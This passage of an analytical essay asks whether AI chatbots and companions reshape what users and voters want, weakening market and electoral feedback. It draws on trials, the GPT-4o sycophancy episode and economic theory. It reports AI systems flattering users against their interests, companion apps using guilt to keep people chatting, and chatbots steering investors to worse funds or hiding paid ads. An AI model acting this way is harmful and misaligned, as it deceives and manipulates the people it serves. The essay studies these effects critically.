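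This is close to a direct counterexample to the prediction. The funds were virtual, and an incentive isn't the same as training, but the AI in the other study also beat people with years of training. The prediction could still be defended on the grounds that investors who pick the worse fund have made a mistake, while Narayanan and Kapoor may have meant people who knowingly harm themselves. Their wording leaves this unclear. But fraudsters mostly rely on mistakes, so a prediction that excluded mistakes would offer limited comfort.

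Even if the prediction holds in its narrowest form, it doesn't refute the argument about preference shaping. Voters who come to like AI companions and then vote to leave them unregulated are acting on their interests as they now see them, so nobody has to talk them into anything they would see as a sacrifice.

The investment result shows that false beliefs can also distort market feedback. A bank whose chatbot sells an inferior fund will see strong sales, even though its customers still want the best return.

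### Which way do chatbots push?

Russell worried that recommenders would make people more extreme, but some writers now expect chatbots to make them more moderate. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, credits a simulation by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* with first prompting the idea. The argument is that social media rewards engagement, whereas a chatbot answers the user's question. AI companies also build mainly for professionals, such as lawyers and bankers, who need accurate answers. People who use a chatbot instead of a feed should therefore get better information and less fringe political content. Kotran cites Pew Research Center surveys in which a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily and 42% used them to search for information.

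This claim is about what companies have reason to build, and Kotran's own verdict is "Definitely maybe". The experiments partly support it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which a chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing views on housing, immigration and the economy. It only succeeded in weakening them, leaving people less confident for up to 21 days. If that result holds generally, a chatbot that flatters partisans may do less to harden their views than many people expect. Less confident people aren't necessarily more moderate, though, since a person can hold an extreme view with some doubt.

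Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots change people's political views when nobody has told them to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's views when told to argue a side, but that ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. The result was precise enough to rule out an effect of the size the researchers had decided in advance would matter. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that a voice assistant with no instruction to take a side still shifted opinions. On a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"), it moved participants by 0.37 toward "not far enough", about as much as a version that argued for "too far" moved people the other way.

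A small influence from an ordinary assistant could matter more than a large one from a propagandist. Rival campaigns can use persuasive chatbots against each other, and their effects will partly cancel out. But if hundreds of millions of people use a few assistants that all lean the same way, the assistants' effects won't cancel out. Their influence might well improve people's views, for example by bringing them closer to what experts know about vaccines. But the public's views would still be partly a product of the systems that those views are supposed to keep in check.

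AI can persuade people in either direction. The models that Costello and colleagues tested promoted conspiracy theories about as readily as they debunked them, but an instruction to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting them. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. One of the petitions in the signing experiments opposed facial recognition, so AI can also recruit people against an AI technology. The argument about feedback depends most on what assistants tell people about AI companies and the laws that govern them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company facing a vote on its own regulation would have an obvious motive to do this, but these experiments don't show any company doing so.

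### The 2026 midterms

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that before the US midterm elections of November 2026, some voters asked chatbots to research their ballots and to help them decide whom to vote for. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns were also trying out AI systems that exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them.

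The eight-week trial's conclusion is less reassuring for voters who ask a chatbot for advice. A chatbot can't force anyone into an open political argument, but these voters start the conversation themselves, just before they vote, when any effect has little time to fade. They are also likely to ask about the contests they know least about, and in the experiments with debaters and tournament winners, the AI's advantage over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue. Still, asking for help with a ballot is different from spending nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade, and an assistant that lays out both candidates' positions may help voters choose what they already want.

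So far there is little sign that chatbots have swung elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. One likely reason is that voters can ignore a text from a campaign, while people in experiments are paid to read long messages from a machine. Simon also thinks persuasive ability may be harder to turn into real influence than the experiments suggest.

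The lack of visible effects is stronger evidence against large shifts in political views than against small ones. If assistants moved the quarter of Americans who use them daily by 1 point, as in the eight-week trial, and moved nobody else, the whole electorate would shift by a quarter of a point. That would change the outcome of only a very close election, and neither the result nor the polls would reveal the cause. Private conversations leave no public record, so outside researchers would need the companies' data, or more long trials with ordinary users, to detect the effect.

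## Do people keep choosing companions and flattering assistants that work against them?

Companies learn what people think of their AI products from ratings, renewals and sales. In experiments, people gave high ratings to a flattering assistant that made them less willing to mend a quarrel. A month with a friendly chatbot left people wanting more AI companionship, though it didn't improve their well-being. Approval can therefore be a poor guide to whether a product is good for its users. Showing that a product has changed what users want is harder, because repeat use from other causes looks the same in sales data.

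### Three reasons to renew

Suppose the woman renewing her AI companion subscription for the twelfth time values an evening with friends at 10 points. When she signed up, she expected an evening with the chatbot to be worth 6, yet she now spends most evenings with it. There are at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Chatbot's worth by her old standards, now that she knows it well | Its worth by her present standards | Added pull of habit | Total, against 10 for friends |
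|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences changed | 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Habit or weak self-control | 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Real benefit | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The company sees the same twelve payments in each of three cases. If her preferences changed, she now judges evenings by a different standard. If it's habit, she would still rather see her friends but opens the app when she is tired. If the benefit is real, her standards haven't changed, and she has learned that the chatbot meets them better than she expected, perhaps because it eases her anxiety.

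Other evidence could distinguish these explanations. Regret and failed attempts to cut down suggest habit. Improvement in something she already cared about, such as her sleep or friendships, suggests that the product benefits her. If she wants the product more, has no regrets and is no better off by her old standards, her preferences have probably changed.

The difference also matters for elections. A smoker who wishes she could quit may vote for higher cigarette taxes, and a companion user with weak self-control may vote for limits that she can't impose on herself. Habit therefore distorts market feedback but leaves democratic feedback mostly intact, while a change in what she wants could distort both.

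### Wanting more and liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial that comes close to testing these explanations. The researchers adjusted an open model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and tried to befriend the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some people discussed personal and emotional subjects, and others discussed UK policy.

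The researchers borrowed the distinction between "liking" and "wanting" from the psychology of addiction. Liking is the pleasure people get from something, and wanting is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people sometimes crave things they no longer much enjoy.

| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +11 points in the first session | Gap shrank to 4 points |
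| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points | Fell for everyone, faster with friendly versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose for everyone, faster with friendly versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Compared at the end, adjusting for intentions at the start |
| Emotional health | No difference | Compared at the end, adjusting for health at the start |
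| Social health | No significant difference | Compared at the end, adjusting for health at the start |

The effect on future intentions is closer to a changed preference than almost anything in the experiments on feeds. The researchers assigned the chatbot versions at random, so the effect can't be explained by lonely people picking the friendlier ones. But they measured intentions at the end of the four weeks, so the change may not have lasted. People may also say they intend to use a companion and never pay for one. In a second trial, with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

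Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by how much their liking and wanting of the chatbot had changed. Both rose in 45% of participants, which could mean either that the chatbot really benefited them or that it changed their preferences. Another 23% wanted the chatbot more but liked it less, which looks more like a habit forming. The rest either lost interest or came to like the chatbot without wanting it more.

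Most of the 23% would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold chatbot. Friendliness produced an estimated one extra case for every 23 people, or about 4 in 100. Among people who had a friendly chatbot and also discussed emotional subjects, the combination closest to a real companion, the estimate was one extra case for every 11. Chance may also explain some of the sorting, because even people whose ratings vary randomly from week to week are placed in one of the four groups.

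The health results are evidence against a real benefit, at least for depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being, but they aren't evidence that friendliness does harm. People who discussed emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy, but no worse than people who had only one conversation all month. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something better, which is a milder criticism than saying the product works against its users.

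A company that adjusted friendliness to maximize ratings could sell the version that people get most attached to. Participants preferred moderate friendliness to either extreme, and attachment also peaked there. On the study's scale, where 0 is the model's default behavior and 1 is the friendliest version, the peak was at 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3.

Using a friendly version for a month also made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. That could affect how they vote on AI laws, but the trial didn't include questions about laws.

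### Heavy use and drawn-out goodbyes

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial in 2025, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it longest each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. However, participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. A companion study of ordinary ChatGPT traffic found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users would poorly represent the people most at risk.

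Some companion apps also make it hard to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies were manipulative. Some appealed to the user's guilt, and others hinted that she was about to miss something. In experiments, people who got such replies sent more messages after saying goodbye, up to 14 times as many in the most extreme case. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did.

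A user who stays ten more minutes because she feels guilty or annoyed still wants to leave, but the company's records show only a longer session. The tactics that kept people in the app longer also made them more inclined to stop using it, so a company that relied on these tactics could lose customers. Market feedback may work here, though more slowly than the company's daily usage figures suggest.

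### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

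Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified. People who used the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

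The experiments had no neutral version. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as agreement. The 13% gap therefore combines the appeal of flattery with the unpleasantness of being criticized by an AI, and nobody knows how much each contributes. The researchers also asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did.

The results show little sign of changed preferences. People liked agreement long before chatbots existed. Participants instead changed their beliefs about who was at fault and their plans for dealing with it. They also misjudged the flattering chatbot, which many described as "objective" or "fair". Similarly, a car owner who can't tell whether a repair was necessary may go back to a dishonest mechanic for years because he is friendly, even though all she ever wanted was a working car.

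In one of the experiments, telling participants that an AI had written a reply made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

Flattery seems to matter less for political opinions. In the voice experiment in *The AI's Poker Face*, the assistant was sycophantic in nearly every conversation. Its sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their views on feminism. A flattering assistant might therefore win customers without changing their political opinions.

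### What users rated highly

These experiments used chatbots that researchers had adjusted, but *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic or study gradual disempowerment, used another AI model to look for conversations in which the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgment or take over her personal decisions. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that relatives were spying on her, or write every message she sent to a boyfriend.

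Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked distorting beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Milder cases were more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to cause one of the three problems.

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with at least moderate potential for harm got more thumbs-up than average. The pattern became more complicated when there were signs that harm had actually happened:

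- Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings.
- Users who had acted against their own values gave well below-average ratings. Some had sent a message that the assistant wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

On this evidence, ratings can correct an assistant only when users recognize what went wrong. The result for users who did recognize it is partly built into the method, since the researchers often identified them by their regret. The result for users who didn't matters more for market feedback, because a company that looked only at ratings would count them as satisfied. However, these users have a false belief rather than a changed preference.

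Raw ratings also differ from what a company trains on. The researchers tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Selecting answers by the model's scores didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. The scores therefore didn't simply reproduce users' preference for such answers, but they didn't counteract it either.

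### Sponsored answers

A shopping assistant can profit from users without acting as a companion. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), marketing professor Jake Teeny worries that an assistant might show a shopper a few options out of hundreds, include one that a sponsor has paid for, and describe it in whatever way is most likely to appeal to her. She would feel that she had chosen freely. The scenario is hypothetical, and Teeny doesn't think this kind of personalization has fully arrived.

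In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues tested whether people notice ads in a chatbot's answers. They gave 179 people a chatbot that either contained no advertising or worked personalized product ads into its answers, with or without a label. People had trouble spotting the ads and rated answers with unlabeled ads more highly. When they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive, so their high ratings had depended on not knowing about it.

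Knowing about a conflict of interest doesn't always protect people, however. It didn't in Herweg's experiment, where a chatbot promoted the worse of two funds. A label may help people object to advertising as a practice without helping them resist a particular recommendation.

Neither experiment shows that people's wants changed. A shopper who buys a sponsored kettle still wants a good kettle. If it leaks, she can return it and leave a bad review, so market feedback can still work. But buyers may never discover that a slightly better fund or a cheaper kettle existed. Users of companions may never discover a problem at all, because they judge the product by feelings it has helped to form.

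### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-known real case involves GPT-4o, a model OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update that made the model much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

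Users' approval contributed to the problem twice. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Before release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

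By Sunday, April 27, early usage and public feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong with GPT‑4o, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

Within a week, users' feedback had helped cause the mistake and then helped correct it. This quick correction is a good example for people who trust markets to discipline companies. But the change was unusually easy to notice, because people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. If GPT-4o had become slightly more flattering each month, its users might not have clearly remembered anything better.

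### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company brought it back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) analyzed posts from the first days of the protest and found language of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Many people described losing the model as though a person had left them.

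On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last. Some users tried to build their own versions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

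The campaign was still going in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By then one supporter was asking OpenAI to publish the finished model so that people could run it themselves, which he compared to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe.

These users weren't asking for the flattering update, which had lasted only a few days. But GPT-4o tended to flatter people before that. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took the sycophantic replies for one of their experiments from a version dated November 2024, five months before the update.

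### Captured demand or a fair complaint?

The protest may have resulted from the model's influence on its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can influence people so much that they oppose its retirement. The paper suggests seeing the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new models were worse. If that's right, people's demands helped to protect the system that had produced those demands, which is a small example of the wider argument about feedback.

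The other reading is that people had found something valuable and were angry when a company took it away. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed an emotional relationship with the model, and 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around it over months. Some posts did both, and about two-thirds did neither. Paying customers in particular complained that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose their own tools. A photographer might complain in much the same way if her favorite film were discontinued, and nobody would take that as evidence that she had been manipulated.

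Attachment alone doesn't settle whether GPT-4o worked against its users, since people also grow attached to things that are good for them. The small number of remaining users doesn't settle it either. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% suggests that most people moved on within months, so the model probably didn't have a very strong hold over them. But only paying subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, so if the figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates how many of those with a choice stayed loyal. The posts probably overstate loyalty, because the people who care most are the most likely to join a campaign.

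The protest influenced later products. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On the first reading, attachments that one model created helped determine what its successors were like, including for people who had never used GPT-4o. On the second, OpenAI was learning what its customers value.

Each of the three explanations for repeat use probably applies to some of the campaigners. A novelist who wrote better with GPT-4o benefited from it. Someone had a habit if she kept returning to it at night and wished she didn't. Someone who used to value blunt advice and now finds it unbearable may have come to want something different. The posts can't show how many people fit each explanation, because they record what people wanted after using the model but not before.

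## Were voters' and consumers' preferences ever independent of those who serve them?

Advertisers and political parties shaped what people wanted long before AI, yet customers still abandoned bad products and voters still removed governments. If that feedback survived advertising, it may survive AI too. This is probably the strongest objection to the argument that shaping preferences undermines feedback. It shows that feedback can work even when people's preferences have been influenced, as they always have been. But feedback does need the firm or government being judged to have limited influence over the people judging it, and AI could remove that limit.

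### Galbraith's dependence effect

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, attacked a standard assumption of his profession, that consumers simply have the wants they have and the economist's job is to find ways of satisfying them. His argument has four steps:

1. Economists defend producing more goods on the grounds that people urgently want them.
2. That defense works only if the wants don't come from production itself.
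3. In a rich society, production creates many wants. It does so passively, when people see what their neighbors have bought, and actively, through advertising.
4. So the fact that new goods satisfy these wants doesn't show that producing them was important.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons visit every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. Other people would have good reason to supply the shirts. But if the man had bred the demons himself, he might wonder whether he needed more shirts or fewer demons. Advertisers similarly create some of the desires that producers satisfy. Galbraith put American spending on advertising at about ten billion dollars in 1956. He thought it worked only on people whose physical needs were well met, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

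The formal conclusion was only that economists could no longer assume that a society that produced more was better off, because it might just have more wants to satisfy. In the same way, the woman who keeps renewing her AI companion subscription may be paying to satisfy a want that the companion created.

### Hayek's reply

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), the economist Friedrich Hayek accepted Galbraith's starting point, writing that people learn nearly all their wants, apart from food, shelter and sex, by seeing others enjoy things. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. By Galbraith's reasoning, he argued, literature would be worthless, because nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature.

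Hayek then pointed out that "wants depend on production" is ambiguous. It can mean that the goods on display are one of many influences on what people want, which is true and harmless. It can also mean that a particular producer decides what particular customers will want, which would be serious, but Hayek thought it was false. Every producer tries to win customers over, but its success depends on what its rivals do and on much else. Producers' "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are only one part of the environment that shapes people's tastes, and customers still choose among the producers.

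Hayek made two further points that bear on AI. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could determine what consumers want. He also argued that even customers who heard from only one producer would be safe from this, because the example of other people would soon outweigh the producer's influence.

Hayek was clearly right that a product's role in creating a preference is no reason to dismiss it, but his point about rivals is weaker. Rivals promote different brands, but they may all push people toward the same kind of product. Suppose five companies advertise AI companions to the same man. Each campaign moves him 4 points toward its own product, 1 point away from each of the four rival products, and 1 point toward spending his evenings with a chatbot. The effects on his choice of brand cancel out, since each product gains 4 points from its own campaign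 and loses 4 to the others. The effects on how he spends his evenings add up to 5 points, although no company determined that result or even aimed at it. Restaurants and sports clubs may run advertisements that encourage him to go out, but his friends don't advertise.

### Friends as a safeguard

Hayek gave no evidence that other people's example outweighs a producer's efforts, but Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, cites some. Studies of how people choose brands of food and soap found that personal contact mattered considerably more than advertising. The linguist William Labov similarly found that people in Philadelphia picked up new ways of speaking from friends and competitors rather than from teachers or radio announcers.

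Bowles, an economist, was mainly interested in how markets, firms and other economic institutions shape preferences. The article includes a model in which people copy a preference partly because it works out well for those who have it and partly because it is common. Suppose a share $p$ of the population prefers evenings with a chatbot (call this preference $x$), and everyone else prefers evenings with friends ($y$). In the model, the preference for chatbots spreads when

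$$\alpha\sigma(p-k) > (1-\alpha)(b_y-b_x)$$

Here $b_x$ and $b_y$ measure how well each group does, $\alpha$ is the weight of conformity in what people copy, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the pull toward the more common preference. At share $k$, conformity favors neither side.

Suppose that $\alpha$ and $k$ are both 0.5, $\sigma$ is 1, and people who prefer chatbots do worse by a constant 0.2. The preference for chatbots then spreads only if more than 70% of people already have it. Below that level, friends' example protects people by making the preference less common, as Hayek expected. Above it, their example spreads the preference even though it leaves people worse off, so friends can also entrench a bad taste that has become normal.

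Bowles also observes that sellers differ in how much they can change their customers. A fruit seller has little reason to care about a stranger's character and no means of altering it. In a lasting relationship, such as a job for life, one side may be able to shape the other's preferences. A monthly subscription to an AI companion looks more like the job, because the company profits from the user's attachment and has months to build it.

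Bowles admits that most of these effects lack evidence that would convince a confirmed skeptic. But if institutions do shape preferences, a sale between two consenting adults may concern other people too. A smoker's taste for cigarettes harms people who never agreed to it. Someone who comes to prefer a chatbot leaves friends with one less person to see. Bowles concludes that markets can fail by spreading the wrong preferences, just as they can by producing too much pollution.

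### Judging markets by opportunity

If preferences always come from somewhere, perhaps economists shouldn't judge markets by how well they satisfy those preferences. In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) proposed judging markets by the opportunities they give people instead. On this view, a market does well if people can get whatever they want and are willing to pay for when they choose, even if their wants are inconsistent. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to a critic, Sugden explains that people can regard their future preferences as their own even if they don't know what those preferences will be or don't like them now.

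By this standard, the companion user is doing fine. She used to prefer her friends and now prefers the chatbot, but she can choose either, which is one more option than she had before. The standard doesn't measure whether her preference is adaptive, meaning adjusted to the options she happens to have.

Sugden values markets for supplying whatever people will pay for, "whether their reasons for wanting it are good, bad or non-existent", not for correcting harmful products. Anyone who takes this view can be relaxed about preference shaping, but they can't cite strong sales as evidence that AI companions are good for people, because on this view sales aren't evidence of benefit.

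A new product can also take opportunities away. If the woman's friends all buy companions and stop going out, she can no longer choose an evening with them, even in a free market. Sugden also accepts that some people want outside limits on their own choices, for example to resist addictive products, and that markets can't be relied on to provide them. If one firm sells her an app that locks the chatbot at night, another will sell her a way around it. Sugden considers such cases exceptional. *Taking psychology seriously*, a response to a later book of his, calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient.

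The criterion is also much harder to apply to elections. When a customer's tastes change, she buys something different, and her neighbors can go on buying what they like. When 15 voters in 100 change their minds about AI companions for teenagers, the law changes for everyone, including the 45 who still oppose the change.

### Schumpeter's manufactured will

Well before Galbraith raised the question about consumers, some political theorists doubted that voters' wants were independent. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that people judge well in matters close to them because they learn from the results. Advertising may have helped create the desire for shoes, but people who have worn many pairs know exactly what they want. Most voters get no such experience from national politics and have little responsibility for the outcome. Politicians and interest groups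 can therefore use the methods of advertising to create a "manufactured will", which is "the product and not the motive power of the political process".

Schumpeter thought these methods had far more scope in politics than in business. He argued that a picture of the prettiest girl who ever lived won't sustain sales of a bad cigarette forever, because smokers will notice that it is bad. Voters usually can't try out a policy as easily as smokers can try a cigarette, and a policy's effects are harder to interpret.

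The cigarette also shows how limited that safeguard is. Smokers could taste bad tobacco at once but not the damage to their lungs. Schumpeter recognized that people can suffer for generations from poor hygiene without connecting it to their illnesses. Someone who uses an AI companion can tell immediately whether a conversation is pleasant, but it is much harder to tell whether a year of conversations has made her lonelier. For slow harms like this, consumers may be no better placed than Schumpeter's voters.

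Even so, Schumpeter granted that past propaganda helps to form a genuine will. He considered a will genuine if, at a given moment, it existed independently of attempts to manufacture it. He admitted that this line is hard to draw, but it suggests asking whether a want would last if the company or party stopped trying to shape it, which is more practical than asking where the want originally came from.

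Schumpeter relied on observation rather than measurement, and the thermostat studies don't fit the most extreme reading of his view. If politicians had manufactured the public's will entirely, we wouldn't expect people to ask so often for something different from what they had.

### Representatives who create interests

Political scientist Lisa Disch starts from similar facts but is much less gloomy about them. *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* (Disch, 2012) argues that representatives help create the interests they claim only to stand for. Disch cites research on how citizens learn, which found that political groups form and define their interests in response to messages and policy proposals from above.

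This is evidence that voters adopt their leaders' positions, but it doesn't always mean that what they want has changed. A factory worker who follows her party's line on a trade treaty may want higher wages, as she always did, and have taken from the party only the belief that the treaty will raise them. But if the party has taught her to see herself as a worker who shares interests with other workers, it may have changed what she wants.

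In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch, then also a city councilor, describes a tension between people wanting to control their representatives and wanting them to be creative and offer things voters hadn't imagined. A politician who only repeated existing opinions couldn't offer voters anything new.

This kind of leadership is hard to distinguish from manipulation. According to *Constituency Deliberation* (2015), deliberative theorists try to distinguish them by singling out representatives who educate their constituents. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, proposes a standard, reflexivity, that applies to the political system as a whole. A defender of AI companies could borrow her general point and argue that the companies also help people discover what they want. However,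 a politician who invents a new cause has opponents with every reason to attack it in public, whereas the five companion companies in the earlier example have no such opponent.

### Interests that form in groups

In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han (2025) criticize research on AI and democracy for treating democracy as a way of adding up people's existing opinions. They argue that people work out their interests in families, churches, unions and parties, so interests form "not exogenously but endogenously".

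One of their examples is ISAIAH, an organizing group in Minnesota that brings together mosques, churches, rural residents and child-care providers. In 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights. The group's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and part of its rural base supported the decision. The leaders of these constituencies already met regularly to negotiate their differences, and after difficult discussions they decided to stay together. The next year, the group helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. Members had adjusted their view of their own interests to fit a shared one, and few people would call that a failure of democracy.

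In Farrell and Han's other example, American doctors and scientists were designing an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, and patients and donors' families joined the debate. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The debate changed both the algorithm and people's views of what a fair one would look like. So people whose preferences are still forming can correct a technology, at least if they know that it affects them and can organize.

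If Farrell and Han are right, the public's preferred level of regulation, $P^*$ in the thermostat model, doesn't exist until people have argued about it. This makes a no-AI baseline harder to imagine, since it has to include the groups and arguments that would have existed without AI. The worry that AI shapes what people want still remains. Farrell and Han ask how AI will affect the ties that hold such groups together. They suspect that campaigns using AI to send each subgroup its own message could win votes but leave supporters with little loyalty to one another. They call this a question for research, and think AI might also help groups find common ground.

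### How much influence can feedback survive?

Hayek asked whether a producer can determine what people want, as if the answer had to be yes or no. A small extension of the thermostat model treats it as a matter of degree. Suppose lawmakers close a fraction $\gamma$ of the gap between preferred and actual regulation each year by changing the law, while the industry closes a fraction $\lambda$ by changing what the public prefers:

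$$\Delta P_t = \gamma R_t, \qquad \Delta P^*_t = -\lambda R_t$$

If both rates stay constant, the gap eventually closes, and the law has moved by

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\lambda}\,R_0$$

where $R_0$ is the original gap. In the earlier example, the public wanted 8 units of regulation and had 3, so $R_0$ was 5. The table assumes that lawmakers close 20% of the gap each year.

| Share of the gap the industry closes each year | Final level of regulation | Share of the original demand that the law meets |
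|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100% |
| 5% | 7 | 80% |
| 20% | 5.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |

Complaints fall to zero in every row. With an influence of 5%, which might describe an ordinary lobbying and advertising campaign, people still get most of what they originally wanted. Feedback could have survived a century of advertising this way. The same campaign does more damage when lawmakers are slow. If they close only 5% of the gap a year, the law meets half of the original demand instead of 80%.

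In the model, a school or church is usually less of a threat to feedback than the industry itself, because it may move $P^*$ up or down but has no particular reason to move it toward whatever the industry already provides. AI would do more damage than advertising did if it raised $\lambda$ well above its old level or changed people faster than lawmakers can respond, even if it didn't determine anyone's wants.

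### What may be new about AI

At least five differences between AI and older forms of influence could have that effect.

| Possible difference | What advertisers and parties could already do | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | Send different messages to different groups | Answer one person's objections as she raises them |
| Continuous contact | Repeat short messages | Talk with someone every day for months |
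| Automated search | Test a few slogans | Score huge numbers of replies and keep the best |
| Concentration | Reach millions of people through a few broadcasters | Put a few models behind many different products |
| Forming and measuring wants together | Persuade people, then wait for sales, polls or votes | Influence a choice and record it in the same system |

Personalization added little persuasive force in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but it may weaken the competition that Hayek relied on. Rivals can't see a claim made in someone's private chat, so they can't answer it as they would a billboard.

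**Continuous contact** has always been available to parents, priests and employers, but a company can now sell it to millions of people. In one trial, eight weeks of covert argument barely changed opinion on an economic policy. In another, people who spent a month with a friendly chatbot were more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who spent a month with a cold one. The trials measured different things, but they suggest that contact may matter more for wants related to the product than for party politics.

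AI companions could also weaken the safeguard that Hayek thought most powerful, because someone who spends most evenings with a chatbot sees less of how other people spend theirs. And if tastes spread mainly through friends, as the research Bowles cites suggests, a companion is much better placed than an advertisement to shape users' tastes, because many users treat it as a friend. It is unclear whether its influence on them comes close to a friend's.

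Picking the best of several replies, a form of automated search, made even a small model much more persuasive. Rival campaigns can use the same method, so much of its effect on elections may cancel out. Companies that make AI companions can use it too, but they all search for whatever keeps people talking to chatbots, so their effects are more likely to add up.

Market concentration matters if the dominant firms all push customers' wants in the same direction. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, published in August 2026, cites research on how economies of scale could concentrate market power in AI. It also cites a study in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above competitive levels without communicating. The study was about prices, not wants, but it shows that firms' efforts can be uncoordinated in Hayek's sense and still follow the same strategy. The number of firms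 is therefore a poor measure of whether customers face independent influences.

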